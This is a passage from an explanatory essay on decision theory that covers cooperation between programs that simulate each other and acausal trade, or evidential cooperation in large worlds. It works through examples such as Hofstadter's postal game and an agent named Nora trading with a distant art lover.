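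A causal theorist can accept this reasoning because a simulated program's choice causes the later ones, but would reject the argument for cooperating with a twin because the twin will probably do the same. The program must still care about the real payoff even if it is simulated, as the copy did in Neal's argument. Dr. Evil's duplicate, by contrast, surrendered to avoid being tortured himself.

The situation is equivalent to a repeated game played in reverse. The deepest simulation finishes first, so it corresponds to the first round, and the real choice corresponds to the last. Only the last round counts, and nobody knows which round that is. Kovařík and colleagues prove that every pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs here as in an endlessly repeated game where each round counts for 1% less than the one before.

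The two games therefore share their drawbacks. Always defecting is still an equilibrium. One program could also extort the other, for instance by threatening to defect forever unless the other lets itself be exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. A fixed limit on the number of simulations is worse still. If the programs know that there can be at most 50, a pair that sees 50 knows it is real and defects. A pair that sees 49 then knows that the pair at 50 will defect regardless, so it defects too, and the same reasoning applies at every lower number.

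Thirding and double halfing agree on the credence of 1%, because no two pairs in the same stack see the same number of simulations. A program doesn't know how many levels there are above it, and the devices' random refusals determine that number, so in Adlam's terms its uncertainty seems only superficially self-locating. Someone who thinks there is no credence Nora ought to have in being the copy could still accept the credence of 1% here.

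The programs must also be unable to tell a simulation from reality. This is easy to arrange if they need little contact with the world. Suppose Alice and Bob each want to donate to a charity if the other does. They can authorise a third party, Cecile, to run two programs whose only input is a list of earlier donations and whose output is an amount up to $100,000. Nothing in the list shows whether the current run is a simulation. But if each program had to send the money from its owner's online bank account, Cecile would need to build a convincing replica of the bank to simulate them.

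### Partners who never meet

Programs can also simulate each other separately. A program that ran its opponent and copied the result would never finish if the opponent did the same. Oesterheld's solution, from 2019, is for each program to cooperate without running its opponent a small proportion of the time, say 1%. The simulations between two such programs eventually stop, and both programs cooperate. A program that always defects against one of them gets an average of 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.03, instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating. But each program still needs the other's code.

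In acausal trade, according to the LessWrong entry of that name, two agents each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, although they may be unable to communicate and may have no direct evidence that the other exists. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, gives the most detailed account of why anyone would do this. He assumes that the universe, or a collection of universes, is large enough to contain many agents who think about such problems much as we do.

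Suppose Nora wants only to reduce suffering, and little suffering is left in her part of the universe. She can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 to her cause, or create a society of happy artists and scientists, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value art and knowledge. Far away, an art lover whose world is full of interesting things could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. Both causes do better if Nora and the art lover each promote what the other values. If they reason similarly enough, Nora's decision to help is evidence that the art lover will help too.

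Nora and the art lover could cooperate in two ways. In the first, the art lover models Nora and helps only if the model shows that she will do her part. In the second, neither checks what the other will do, and Nora relies on the correlation between their choices. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections*, an online guide to the idea under its later name, uses "acausal trade" only for the first. One commenter doubted that the two are so different, because Nora's choice might stop being correlated with the art lover's once she starts taking the correlation into account. She therefore has to consider whether the art lover is doing the same, which is already a kind of mutual modelling.

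Nora should usually want better information when the agents model each other, because it makes the trade safer, but when she relies on correlation it can ruin the trade. Oesterheld imagines Douglas Hofstadter running a game by post in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. A postal worker who predicts the replies almost perfectly tells one player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. That player's choice is then no longer much evidence about the others' choices, so she defects. If the postal worker tells every player something similar, they all have the same reason to defect.

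### What has to match

An exact copy of an agent would be enough for cooperation, but the agent wouldn't need to trade with a copy that already wanted the same things. Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate by checking that they are identical, but an extra space in one program might end the cooperation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call such arrangements "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

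In Hofstadter's game, even a weak correlation between the players' choices can favor cooperation. Each of the 20 players can give every other player $2 or keep $5 for herself. If they all give, each gets $38, and if they all keep the money, each gets $5. Suppose one player's decision to give is evidence that raises the probability of each other player giving by r. Her expected gain from giving is then 19 × $2 × r − $5, which is positive whenever r is above about 13%. Near-copies with different childhood memories would easily exceed that threshold, and strangers who had read the same books about decision theory might too. A causal decision theorist would keep the $5 whatever r was.

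The correlation has to come from the reasons for the choice, though. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who wants a rule that makes it rational for everyone except people called Dennis to cooperate. He prefers this rule because it benefits him, and the same reasoning would lead a player called Dana to exempt herself instead. So Dennis can't use their similarity to exploit her. They share a way of getting from one's own goals to a decision about cooperating, which is more abstract than a preference for his money or hers. This shared method resembles the small decision procedure that Soares distinguished from the whole person.

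Agents who agree to cooperate still have to choose the terms. In another of Oesterheld's examples, three players own different amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake and have different tastes. Infinitely many ways of sharing the cake would make them all better off, but they can't discuss which to choose. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem in which the players are also uncertain about each other's values and circumstances.

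### Is the model too coarse?

The art lover has never examined Nora. It may know only that species like hers probably evolve somewhere, so its model of her is a rough model of a typical decision-maker. If that model would cooperate whatever Nora did, the art lover will help her cause anyway, and she loses nothing by keeping her resources. The model resembles the one-line program that prints "one box", which can be right about Nora without depending on anything she decides. Nora also has to guess which partners exist. A contributor to *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, an online discussion, compares this to Pascal's wager, where any number of rival gods might reward a person's faith, and each would want something different.

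One reply is that the model needs to match only the part of Nora that makes this decision. Oesterheld points out that evidential theorists can have any values and can estimate probabilities in many different ways. If the art lover works through the same argument for cooperation as Nora, her conclusion is evidence about the art lover's, however little the art lover knows about her childhood. *Acausal normalcy*, an online essay, suggests that agents could also write proofs about each other, which avoids the endless regress of nested simulations. A proof that the art lover will cooperate if Nora does would connect their choices without reproducing either agent. But to write one, Nora would need to know exactly how the art lover decides, which she can't find out about someone she has never met.

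Oesterheld also replies that a weak correlation is enough if there are many agents. If Nora's cooperation is evidence that each of a billion agents is one percentage point more likely to cooperate, she can expect ten million more of them to do so. But some of these agents share her values, and when they cooperate they stop working for her cause. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't.

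Suppose that half of the agents, including Nora, want less suffering and half want more art. As before, each can produce 1 for its own cause or 100 for the other. If Nora cooperates, the chance that each agent who shares her values cooperates rises by 50 percentage points, but the chance for each art lover rises by only 1 point. For every hundred agents on each side, her cause loses 50 (50 × 1) and gains 100 (1 × 100), so she should still cooperate. If helping the other cause produced only 20, her cause would lose 50 and gain 20, and she should not. With enough agents, only the relative strength of the two correlations matters, even if both are weak. Nobody has a way to measure that, and Nora knows least about distant agents with different values.
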